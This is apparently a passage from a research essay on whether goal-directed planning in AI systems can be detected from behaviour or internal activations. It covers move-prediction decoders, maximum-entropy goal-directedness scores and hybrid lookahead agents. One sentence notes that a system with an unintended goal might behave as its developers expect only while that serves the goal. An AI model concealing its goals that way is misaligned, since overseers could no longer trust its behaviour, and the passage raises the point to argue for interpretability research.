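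A decoder trained to predict the model's next ten moves got the first move right in 41.5% of cases using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and in 66.5% using activations from afterward. It got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about a longer plan, but mostly about the next move.

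### Why behavior alone can't identify a full search

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends only on a system's policy. A mouse that acts on reflex, one that looks one step ahead and one that searches the whole maze all score 0.69 if they always go to the cheese. Everitt and colleagues' score depends only on results, so it can't distinguish these mice either. A full search can score lower than a reflex if its map of the maze is wrong.

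Testing systems in more varied situations helps, but a network trained on equally varied situations can pass the tests using heuristics. The scores also depend on which situations are tested. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the environment. A system with an unintended goal might also behave as its developers expect as long as that serves the goal, which is one reason Arghal and colleagues also want evidence from inside the system.

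A hybrid and a full search with the same objective choose differently only where a result lies beyond the hybrid's lookahead and its evaluator misjudges the states along the way. In the corridor, moving the key to square −4 revealed that the agent with a depth of 10 was not doing a full search, but it would not have revealed this for an agent with a depth of 14. A researcher who knows the depth of the lookahead and what the evaluator rewards can construct a situation where the two systems choose differently. Without that knowledge she has to guess where to test, and a hybrid that passes every test may still fail when the result is one step further away than in any of them.
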